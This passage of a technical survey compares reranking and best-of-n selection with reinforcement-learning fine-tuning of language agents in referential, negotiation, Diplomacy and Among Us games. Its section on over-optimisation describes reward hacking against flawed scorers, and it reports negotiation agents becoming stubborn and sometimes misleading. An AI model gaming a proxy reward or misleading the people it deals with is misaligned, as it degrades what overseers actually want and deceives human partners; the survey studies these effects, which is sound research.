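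But the network has to be able to use that information. The network that Andreas and Klein trained to imitate their reranker saw both scenes in full and had to find the difference itself. When the scenes differed in one object, people given its messages succeeded 44% of the time, no better than guessing.

Fried and colleagues ran the opposite test, removing the distractors from a reranker so that it chose captions only by how well they matched the target. A separate listener model then found the target 57.5% of the time, down from 77.3% when the reranker used the distractors. The listener scored 54.2% with captions from the captioner alone, so removing the distractors erased about six-sevenths of the reranker's gain. The test used photographs, nine distractors and a machine listener, so the proportion may not hold for people and cartoon scenes. Still, the result suggests that a noisy channel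 without the distractor would have had only a small lead over greedy captioning.

Lazaridou and colleagues gave the reranker both images but the fine-tuned speaker only one, so the comparison was not fair. Their result is good evidence that reranking is a convenient way to add a second image to a captioner that takes one, but weaker evidence that selecting sentences is a better way to learn from a reward than changing weights.

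### Separate sessions and a single penalty

Differences between sessions may also have affected the human evaluation. To keep people from getting used to one speaker's habits, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped similar speakers and collected the judgements in three sessions, with the captioners and rerankers in one and the fine-tuned and multi-task speakers in another. The noisy channel's lead over greedy captioning therefore comes from a single session, but every comparison between a fine-tuned speaker and a reranker or plain captioner is across sessions. People who had just read a run of messages like "camping camping" may have taken less care over the next sensible one.

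A frozen listener model trained on human captions provides a check on the human results, because the order of the messages does not affect it. It found the target 84% of the time with the noisy channel, 73% with greedy captioning and 63% with plain fine-tuning, the same ranking as with human listeners. With KL-penalised fine-tuning, however, it scored 77%, above greedy captioning. The finding that plain fine-tuning damages the messages therefore looks secure, but the finding that fine-tuning with a KL penalty is worse than no task training depends entirely on human judgements from separate sessions.

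The result also depends on the strength of the penalty. The paper reports only one weight, 0.1, chosen on the validation scenes. With a strong enough penalty, the speaker would hardly move from the captioner and would score about 78% with people, so some weights would have avoided the fall. It is unknown whether any weight would have beaten the captioner. The training partner also mattered. When the reward came from the frozen listener, people succeeded 75% of the time with the KL-penalised speaker, still well below the 86% and 87% they reached with the rerankers.

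### Fine-tuning with larger models

Later results are more favourable to fine-tuning. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) had already reported that rewarding captions for telling images apart made them more useful to people, and that giving this reward more weight helped more. Three newer experiments started from much larger pretrained models. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) used a captioner based on GPT-2. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (Tang, Mao and Suhr, 2024) used LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images and text and writes text. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) used a similar model, Molmo-7B. The table gives the success of human listeners in each experiment.

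| Experiment | Base model | Best fine-tuned speaker | Human-written messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessì and colleagues | 36.2% | 47.6% | 42.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | 58.9% | 69.3% | 90.6% |
| Wright and Suhr | 75.2% | 86.0% | 92.5% |

The games differ too much to compare the rows, but in each game a policy-gradient method made a speaker's messages 10 or 11 points more useful to people.

Dessì and colleagues' experiment bears most directly on the 2020 result, because their speaker also saw only the target. They trained it using REINFORCE, with CLIP as the listener that had to find the target among 100 images. People then had to find the target among ten similar images. The speaker can't have adjusted its message to a particular distractor, so it must have learned to describe images in ways that tend to set them apart. Its captions used far more colour words than the base model's. Fine-tuning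 a speaker that doesn't see the distractors can therefore help people, so the poor result in 2020 needs another explanation.

There are several possible explanations, but no experiment separates them. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and stayed frozen, so it couldn't adapt to a new code from the speaker. The reward was the log probability that CLIP gave to the target, which carries more information than a win or a loss. The base model also had more room to improve, because it was trained on descriptions attached to images on the web, which are often vague. For one picture it wrote "digital art selected for the #", where the fine-tuned speaker wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

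The same experiment shows a weakness in measuring drift by overlap with reference texts. On these web images, the captions' CIDEr score, another measure of overlap with human captions, fell from 87.2 to 55.3 as people's success rose. Dessì and colleagues had moved the speaker away from one style of human writing and towards plainer English.

In Tang and colleagues' game, the speaker describes one of three identical balls in a room to a listener standing somewhere else. The speaker can see all three balls, so it has the information that the fine-tuned speaker of 2020 lacked. Training used 200 descriptions, each with the choices of three human listeners. It shortened the average description from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 16, almost exactly the length of human descriptions. On a smaller set of scenes, rewarding only the successful descriptions raised people's success rate from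 59.7% to 65.6%. Also using information about which wrong ball the listener had picked raised it to 69.2%.

Wright and Suhr found an even stronger dependence on the reward. Their speaker sees a photograph with one object marked and has to get a person to click on that object. They trained eight versions from the same base model using REINFORCE and a KL penalty, and people's success rates ranged from 66.8% to 86.0%. Three of the eight versions did worse than the base model. The worst was rewarded only for the words up to the point where a listener model first located the object, and its messages averaged two words. The best was rewarded for success, and its messages grew from 15 words to 18, whereas people needed about three. One of the more successful versions told the listener that a bowl "is highlighted by a red box", referring to the mark on the speaker's own copy of the photograph.

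With a suitable reward and a strong base model, fine-tuning doesn't have to leave people worse off as it did in 2020. These experiments can't show whether it beats reranking, because none of them tested a reranker on the same base model. Fried and colleagues compared ways of selecting captions but included no fine-tuned speaker. There appears to be no replication of the 2020 comparison with modern models, and no other test that compares reranking and policy-gradient fine-tuning using the same model, images and human listeners.

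Reranking could also do worse in such a test. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that their method would do poorly with a general language model like GPT-2, because its samples depend only weakly on the situation and perhaps none of the 20 would fit the target. This matters less for current models that take the image as input. People found the right object 75% of the time with Molmo's descriptions before any fine-tuning, so most sets of 20 would probably contain a usable description.

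## How far can selection move a model, and when does it fail?

Whatever the scorer, choosing among $n$ samples can make a message at most $n$ times as probable as it was under the base model. This limit keeps a reranker from adopting strings that the base model almost never writes, but it also excludes useful messages that are just as rare. It gives little protection against a bad message that the base model writes occasionally and the scorer rates highly, because with enough samples that message will appear and be selected.

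### A ceiling for every message

A reranker can send a message $m$ only if at least one of its $n$ samples is $m$. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, work out the probability exactly. Each of the $n$ samples is equally likely to be the one that puts $m$ forward, so it is enough to look at one of them and multiply by $n$:

$$\pi_{\text{sel}}(m) = n\,\pi_0(m)\,\Pr(\text{sample 1 wins} \mid \text{sample 1 is } m) \;\le\; n\,\pi_0(m).$$

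The last factor is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The ceiling therefore holds however the winner is chosen, whether the selector is learned, broken or malicious. It also applies to groups of messages. If one in 1,000 of a captioner's captions is ungrammatical, a selector choosing among 20 candidates will pick an ungrammatical one at most 2% of the time.

Policy-gradient fine-tuning has no such limit. The speaker that repeated "camping" produced a string with a log probability of −442 under a separate language model. If the captioner gave that string a similar probability, a reranker would have to draw about $e^{442}$ samples per message to send it regularly.

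### The two directions of KL divergence

The ceiling limits the log of the probability ratio to $\ln n$, and therefore the KL divergence of the selected messages from the base model is also at most $\ln n$. For 20 samples, that is 3.00 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

Best-of-$n$ has a tighter bound. Let $u$ be a message's percentile, the share of the base model's output that scores no higher. For one random sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ such values has density $n u^{n-1}$, which Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, use for the same purpose. Best-of-$n$ therefore multiplies a message's base probability by $n u^{n-1}$, and the divergence is the average log of that factor:

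$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln(n u^{n-1})\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 20$ this gives 2.05 nats. The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although papers on alignment had long reported it as exact. For a model with two equally likely outputs, best-of-$n$ sends the better one nearly every time as $n$ grows. The divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula works well when the same message rarely appears twice among the samples. The paper shows that its error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely message. With 20 samples and no caption more probable than 1 in 10,000, the error is below 0.08 nats.

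Taking the divergence in the other direction gives a very different number. If there are no ties, the same density yields

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_n) = -\int_0^1 \ln(n u^{n-1})\,du = n - 1 - \ln n,$$

which is about 16 nats for $n = 20$. Half of the base model's output scores below the median. Best-of-20 sends something from that half only if all 20 samples fall there, which happens about once in a million messages. So selection rarely says anything strange, but it stops saying most ordinary things. Sullivan and Koller's definition of language drift uses this second direction, so by their measure a reranker can drift a long way while every sentence it sends is normal English.

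The 16-nat figure applies to one target paired with one distractor. A reranker will reject a caption about a tent when both pictures have one, but may choose it when only the target does. Across many distractors, it will therefore select a wider range of its captioner's outputs than this figure suggests.

Even 2.05 nats, or almost three bits, leaves plenty of room for pragmatic drift. A private code for a game with two images, such as mentioning Mike whenever the target is the darker picture, needs only one bit.

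### When none of the samples is useful

If each sample has probability $p$ of being a useful message, $n$ samples contain at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The table lists this probability alongside the two divergences.

| Samples | Divergence from base (upper bound) | Opposite direction (no ties) | Chance of a useful message, $p = 0.05$ | Chance of a useful message, $p = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
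| 4 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 19% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 16.0 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 94.4 | 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | nearly 100% | 63% |

These are limits for a perfect scorer. A real one may also overlook the useful message when it does appear.

Results can level off even when more samples would turn up a better message. Beirami and colleagues computed a case with five outputs, in which the best had a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four were equally likely. The divergence levelled off early and began to rise again only at around 10,000 samples, when selection started to find the best output.

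$p$ depends on how closely the base model's output fits the situation, which is why Lazaridou and colleagues warn about GPT-2. In the table, raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.05 helps a 20-sample reranker as much as drawing 1,000 samples would. Giving the base model better information, such as by showing it the distractor, may therefore help far more than increasing $n$.

### Long messages and the cost of sampling

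Useful samples become rarer as messages get longer. If a message needs five useful sentences, and each independently has a 20% chance of being useful, about one in 3,100 samples will succeed. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove a general version of this for a score averaged over independent symbols. The number of samples needed to raise the average by a fixed amount grows exponentially with length, because long samples all have nearly the same average.

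Choosing one sentence at a time avoids most of this sampling. With 20 candidates for each of the five sentences, or 100 sampled sentences in total, all five chosen sentences are useful 94% of the time. But the scorer must be able to judge unfinished messages, and the limit on how much selection can raise a message's probability is much higher. Each choice can multiply a probability by up to 20, so five choices can multiply it by up to 3.2 million. Fried and colleagues' method selects at every word, which raises the limit further.

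A reranker has to generate a full set of samples for every message, whereas a fine-tuned speaker needs extra computation only during training and then writes each message in a single attempt. The benefit of adding samples also shrinks quickly. Beirami and colleagues show that the output selected from $n$ samples scores higher than a fresh sample from the base model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 95% for 20 samples and 99% for 100. If scores follow a normal distribution, the selected output averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean with 20 samples, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. Training a model on the selected outputs, as Andreas and Klein did, avoids the repeated sampling, but the $n/(n+1)$ limit no longer applies.

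Beirami and colleagues also analyse a speaker that keeps sampling until a message passes a threshold. If 5% of samples pass, it needs 20 draws on average, the same number as best-of-20, but it gets better scores and moves further from the base model. Its messages beat a fresh sample 97.5% of the time, and its distribution is 3.00 nats from the base model's.

### How best-of-n relates to KL-penalised reinforcement learning

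Best-of-$n$ and the KL penalty both trade reward against distance from the base model. The penalised objective has a known optimum,

$$\pi_\beta(m) = \frac{\pi_0(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{m'} \pi_0(m')\,e^{r(m')/\beta}.$$

This follows from substituting $\pi_\beta$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. The divergence has its minimum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so the best policy is the base distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Policy-gradient training searches for this policy by changing the model's weights.

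Best-of-$n$ reweights the same base distribution by $n u^{n-1}$. This factor depends only on the order of the scores, while $e^{r/\beta}$ depends on the size of the gaps between them. The three captions from the earlier invented example show the difference, assuming the captioner writes no others. The last column uses $\beta = 0.49$, which gives the hat caption the same probability as best-of-2.

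| Caption | Listener score | Base | Best-of-2 | Reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenny is by the tent | 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 34% |
| Mike and Jenny are camping | 0.55 | 20% | 24% | 15% |
| Jenny is wearing a hat | 0.95 | 30% | 51% | 51% |

The first two captions have almost the same score, so reweighting keeps them close to their original proportions. Best-of-2 makes them about equally common because one ranks just above the other.

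The two methods agree exactly if $r/\beta$ equals $(n-1)\ln u$ plus a constant. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for a single output with no tied rewards, this is the only way they can agree. To meet this condition, the rewards must have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it, and few real scorers would behave this way.

The two methods converge under broader conditions when outputs are very long. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, showed this for models that draw each token independently and rewards that are a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that is a sum of local terms. They prove that the divergence per token between the two distributions shrinks to zero as the output gets longer, though the total divergence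 can still grow.

These assumptions fit referential games poorly, because a listener's score doesn't break down into scores for separate words and captions are short. The number of samples needed for a given divergence per word also grows exponentially with length. Twenty samples allow a divergence of up to half a nat per word in a six-word caption, but a 200-word message would need about $10^{43}$ samples for the same divergence per word.

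Away from this limit, the methods differ most on rare messages. Suppose "hat jenny hat" has a base probability of 0.001 and the highest listener score of any string. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimal agent under KL-penalised training comes closer to sending it every time. An agent using best-of-20 can send it at most 2% of the time. At a moderate $\beta$, the KL penalty also discourages such strings, but a large enough reward can always overcome it.

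In practice, a trained model may not reach the optimum. Yang and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-$n$ earned more reward than reinforcement learning at a given divergence, which would be impossible if the trained models were optimal. How close best-of-$n$ itself comes to the optimum depends partly on whether success is measured by win rate or average reward. Beirami and colleagues computed an example with three outputs in which its win rate was almost optimal at every divergence, even though its probabilities were quite different from those of the optimum. In another three-output example, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues found that its average reward stayed clearly below the optimum until $n$ reached about 50. Win rate, like best-of-$n$ itself, depends only on the order of the scores, while average reward also depends on the gaps between them.

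### Over-optimisation when the scorer is flawed

So far the scorer has been right about which message is best. Now suppose it makes one mistake and ranks garbled strings above good captions. In this invented example, 5% of a captioner's samples are good captions, which people understand 95% of the time. Another 0.1% are garbled strings. People can only guess at these, so they are right 50% of the time. The scorer ranks the remaining captions last, and people understand those 60% of the time.

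| Samples | Human success | Messages that are garbled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 82% | 2% |
| 100 | 91% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 99% |

The average score rises all the way down the table, while human success rises and then falls. Selection alone causes this fall. It is an example of over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which further gains on an imperfect measure reduce what it was meant to measure. A small $n$ mostly avoids the garbled strings here because they are fifty times rarer than the good captions. If they were equally common, the scorer would choose them more often than the good captions at every $n$.

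Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models to predict its preferences. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, both with best-of-$n$ and with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-$n$ both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so two methods at the same divergence may not have exploited the proxy equally.

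Andreas and Klein's reranker hadn't reached this turning point even with 1,000 candidates, so over-optimisation doesn't always happen at practical values of $n$. Whether it does depends on how often the base model writes something that the scorer overrates.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that selection can fail when the best message is rare in the base model's output, even if the scorer is accurate on average. They measure the scorer's error as an average over the base model's samples. A message that makes up one sample in 1,000 barely affects this average, so the scorer can be entirely wrong about it and still have a low average error. In the simplest case, where one message is best, their coverage coefficient is 1 divided by that message's base probability. They prove that for any selection method there are cases in which the expected loss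 is at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is the coefficient and $\varepsilon^2$ the mean squared error. With a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is about 0.06 for a best message with probability 0.05, and 0.40 for one with probability 0.001. Drawing more samples can make the rare message appear, but it doesn't correct the scorer's error on that message.

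They also prove that in some cases best-of-$n$ performance must eventually fall as $n$ grows. Their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, used an imperfect reward model to choose the answers. As $n$ grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

### Softer selection

A simple change is to let lower-scoring candidates win sometimes. In soft best-of-$n$, the method Mayrink Verdun and colleagues introduce, candidate $m_i$ wins with probability

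$$\frac{e^{r(m_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(m_j)/\beta}}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes best-of-$n$. When $\beta$ is very large, the choice is random, so the speaker behaves like the base model. The random version of reranking described earlier has the same form, with the log of the combined score as $r$ and $\beta = 1$.

As the number of samples grows, soft best-of-$n$ approaches the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning without any training. For rewards between 0 and 1, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that

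$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{n,\beta}) \;\le\; \ln\!\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)\Big),$$

where $\pi_{n,\beta}$ is the distribution of the selected messages. With 20 samples, the bound is 0.07 nats at $\beta = 0.5$, so the match is close. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 5.6 nats, which guarantees very little. The result is purely theoretical, and they list tests on real generative models as future work.

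Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study the method with a flawed scorer. They show that its divergence from the base model is at most

$$\ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-R/\beta}},$$

where $R$ is the highest possible reward. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this is 1.72 nats for 20 samples and never more than 2 nats, however many samples one draws. With plain best-of-$n$, every increase in $n$ pushes harder towards the scorer's favourites. Here $\beta$ sets a limit to the pressure.

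Soft selection also has a drawback, because the speaker sometimes passes over the best candidate. Aminian and colleagues derive upper limits on the loss compared with always sending the truly best message. For best-of-$n$, the limit depends on the scorer's largest error on any message. For the soft version, it depends on an average that gives less weight to extreme errors, plus a term that grows with $\beta$. They conclude that some intermediate $\beta$ can be better when the scorer is poor. This conclusion compares only the upper limits, so it doesn't prove that the actual loss is smaller.

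Their experiment gives some support. A small language model, OLMo-2 1B, answered prompts from a safety test, and another language model judged the results. When a weak reward model chose the answers, they got worse at large $n$, and softer selection reduced the decline.

Huang and colleagues propose a stricter remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, which replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence. This divergence averages the probability ratios, where KL averages their logs, so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily. As a result, a message's weight grows only linearly with its score above a cut-off, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. The method applies these weights by rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with a probability based on its weight. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's performance doesn't fall as $n$ increases, and on GSM8K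 its accuracy held up where that of best-of-$n$ declined.

More training data for the scorer also allows stronger selection, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used up to 300,000 comparisons to train a proxy. The improvement in gold score was roughly proportional to

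$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence allowed from the base model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, for best-of-$n$ and for reweighting alike. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, further optimisation brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. Since $K$ for best-of-$n$ grows like $\ln n$, the number of candidates can increase about in proportion to the number of comparisons. When data is the limit, however, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 improves the gain by only about a quarter.

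This law assumes that the training labels come from the judge whose approval matters. Lazaridou and colleagues' selectors had plenty of data, but it came from a co-trained listener, so more of it would not have helped them learn where people read the messages differently from that listener.

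## What happens when candidates are chosen for their value in negotiation and strategy games?

In two negotiation experiments, agents that chose among candidate messages by predicted outcome earned more points against people than agents that fine-tuned the same network with policy gradients. The chosen messages were still English, but the agents became stubborn and sometimes misleading. Scoring messages is also harder in negotiation than in a referential game, where one message decides the outcome and can be scored directly. An offer's value depends on the replies that follow and the final deal, so the scorer has to predict the rest of the conversation.

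### Simulating the rest of the conversation

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) uses a newly collected set of 5,808 written negotiations between people. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), and each player's private values for the items add up to 10 points. When one player declares a deal, both separately enter the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score zero. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

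A recurrent network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluently but gave in too easily, partly because there are only a few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a new one. The probability of making a new offer is split among many messages, so an agent that favours probable messages tends to accept.

Dialogue rollouts change how the agent picks its message but not the network's weights. They require a network that has learned both players' lines, so that it can continue a conversation by itself.

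1. Sample 10 candidate replies from the network.
2. For each candidate, have the network write the rest of the conversation five times, playing both sides.
3. Work out the agent's points in each simulated ending, and average them.
4. Send the candidate with the highest average.

The estimated value of a candidate $m$ is

$$V(m) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} r(o_k)\,p(o_k \mid x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is a simulated conversation, $o_k$ is the division that the network reads from it, and $r(o_k)$ is what that division is worth to the agent. The factor $p(o_k \mid x_k)$ is the network's confidence in its reading. It lowers the value of conversations that end ambiguously, since conflicting entries earn nothing. This is best-of-10 with no prior in the score.

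In an invented example, accepting the current offer is worth 6 points. A counter-offer leads to 8 points in four of five simulations and to no deal in the fifth, for an average of 6.4, so the agent sends the counter-offer. If the simulated partner was inaccurate and real people walked away two times in five, the counter-offer would be worth only 4.8 on average, and accepting would have been better.

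### Results against the imitation agent and against people

Lewis and colleagues compared rollouts with REINFORCE fine-tuning of the same network, and also combined the two. The scores in the table count failed negotiations as zero, and the partner's score is listed second. A deal is Pareto-optimal if neither side could gain without the other losing.

| Agent | Score against the supervised agent | Agreed | Pareto-optimal | Score against people | Agreed | Pareto-optimal |
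|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (imitation only) | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 49.6% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 58.6% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 63.7% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuned with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 74.8% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Every method helped against the supervised agent, and the combination helped most. People were harder to pressure into concessions. The combined agent averaged 8.0 points in the deals it closed with them, but over two-fifths of its negotiations failed. Lewis and colleagues conclude that pursuing the goal also worked better than imitation with people. That holds for completed deals, but with failures included, only the agent that used rollouts without fine-tuning scored higher than the supervised one. The combined agent outscored its human partners,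 but the two sides together averaged 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 when people faced the supervised agent.

The goal-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the supervised agent, but people often preferred no deal to giving in. The supervised agent was also the partner in fine-tuning and the model used in the simulations, so both methods had optimised against a partner that gave in too easily. Combining them made the problem worse.

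### How far the language moved

When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents during fine-tuning, the language diverged from English. They then froze the partner and made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. They do not report results without the supervised updates, so it is unclear how much each measure helped prevent the divergence.

With both in place, the fine-tuned network's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per word, and lower values mean that the model predicts the text better. Both networks predicted the same human text, so the KL divergence from human language to the model increased by about 0.07 nats per word. That is a small change, but perplexity on human messages doesn't directly test the messages that the network itself writes.

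On a second measure, rollouts moved the agent's preferences much further from human choices. Lewis and colleagues had each agent rank 2,083 human messages at every turn and recorded the position of the one the person had sent. The average rank was 522 for the supervised agent, 518 after fine-tuning and 844 with rollouts. The rollout agent used the same weights as the supervised one, so the difference comes from selection. As described earlier, a reranker keeps the base model's English but stops saying most of the ordinary things. Lewis and colleagues point out that such a divergence may reflect a different strategy rather than worse language.

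### Separating the meaning of a message from its wording

Choosing among ten candidate messages achieves little if they all make the same offer in different words. Fine-tuning, as described earlier, damages grammar. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, tried to solve both problems by splitting the agent in two.

First, they trained a network to assign each message one of 50 codes. The code has to help predict the next message and the eventual deal, but it doesn't have to help reproduce the message. Messages with the same effect on the negotiation therefore tend to share a code even if their words differ. For example, "i want the hat" shared a code with a longer message that asked for the hat and offered everything else. Then they trained a second network to choose a code, given the agent's values and the conversation, and a third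 to turn the code into a sentence. The third network isn't given the agent's values, so its sentence depends heavily on the code.

Reinforcement learning can now update only the network that chooses codes. Yarats and Lewis found that doing this in self-play raised the reward while the model still predicted human dialogue well, whereas updating all the weights led to high rewards but poor language. The agent with only the code-choosing network updated repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent that had all its weights trained and supervised updates mixed in.

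Rollouts also improve, because the agent can draw candidates with different codes. An agent using these more varied candidates scored 7.36 against an agent with ordinary rollouts, compared with 6.57 for ordinary candidates.

In 1,415 dialogues, people then negotiated with an agent or another person and rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Score against people | Language rating |
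|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word network | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word-by-word, reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Word-by-word, rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| Network with codes | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Network with codes, reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Network with codes, rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Another person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

With either network, rollouts earned about a point more than reinforcement learning but had the lowest language ratings. Because rollouts leave the weights unchanged, people may have been reacting to what the agents chose to say. The rating differences are only around 0.1 and the table gives no margins of error, so they could be due to chance. The agent with codes also contradicted itself more often within a message, 23 times in 1,000 dialogues against 11 for a comparable network without codes.

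### Cicero: planning moves before writing messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar division to a much harder game with Cicero, an agent built at Meta. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private pairs, where no promise is binding, and then everyone moves at once.

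Cicero first plans its moves. It predicts what each player will do by assuming that the player chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

where $u$ is the expected value of the moves and $\tau$ is a model that imitates human moves, given the board and the conversation. This is the KL-penalised objective from earlier with moves in place of messages. The values come from reinforcement learning in self-play, but only over moves. No reward ever updates the language model.

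Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 12.9 million messages from human games. Its input includes the board, the conversation and an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and the recipient. During play, the planner supplies Cicero's intended move and the move that is best for Cicero among those the recipient might plausibly make. If the plan is to take Bulgaria with Italy's support, the model might write a message asking Italy for that support.

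Two expert players on the team judged unfiltered messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

| What the language model sees | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Even the best version contradicted the board in about one message in eight, so Cicero filters its drafts. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe sixteen classifiers that look for nonsense. Each is trained to tell human messages from damaged ones, such as messages with a place name swapped or with half the words masked and filled in by a weaker model. Cicero rejects a draft if any of the classifiers flags it. On a set of 362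 messages they caught 83% of the nonsense, and in the games against people they rejected 53% of drafts. Another filter rejects messages that make Cicero's planned move seem less likely.

Cicero's value filter comes closest to reranking. For each of eight drafts, Cicero predicts how the recipient's moves would change after reading it and computes the value of its own planned move against them. If the drafts differ enough in value, it discards the worst three and picks at random among the other five. This can make a draft at most 1.6 times as probable as before, compared with up to eight times for best-of-8. Brown and colleagues chose the gentler rule to avoid the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. Experts compared accepted messages with rejected ones, and when they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time.

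Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, with five-minute negotiation periods and opponents who didn't know that one player was a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The conversations appear to have helped, because Cicero's final orders coordinated better with other players' units than the orders it had planned before each conversation, though less well than the orders of human pairs.

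The filters' contribution is unknown because the ablations used simulated opponents. Cicero scored 32.0% against six agents that imitated human players. Removing the intents or the filters left the score unchanged or raised it, because Cicero then sent more messages. The imitation agents had learned to associate frequent friendly messages with friendly moves, and they responded to the number of messages much more than to their content. Winning against these agents therefore can't show whether the messages make sense to people, just as success with a co-trained listener couldn't show this in the referential game.

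### Language models trained for bargaining and social deduction

More recent work often trains the language model itself. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a text version of the game Among Us. Several crewmates do tasks while a hidden imposter kills them one at a time. When someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote to eject a suspect.

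Winning is a poor guide to which messages helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added a reward for each message. Between messages, the game asks every living crewmate for the probability that each player is the imposter. If $B_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that they give to the true imposter, the speaker earns

$$B_t - B_{t'},$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. A message that moves two crewmates from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.6. The crewmates also learn by supervised training to identify the imposter from what they have seen and read, which makes their beliefs worth influencing.

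The complete method won twice as often as reinforcement learning with the game reward alone. Most of the gain came from training the listeners, and the message reward added relatively little.

Three measures kept the discussions in English. A KL penalty discouraged the model from diverging from its base model, and when the penalty's weight was too low, every model produced random tokens within a few iterations. The model also trained on predicting the game's text descriptions, because otherwise the codes for game actions appeared in the discussion. The third measure was to keep one crewmate's weights fixed. Without this, crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which won nearly every game against an imposter that hadn't adapted.

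The resulting messages are readable but often make little sense. In one sample, a crewmate claims that "Player Orange killed Player Red" while Red is taking part in the discussion. Sarkar and colleagues tested the agents with other models, so the agents' win rates don't show how well a person could play alongside them.

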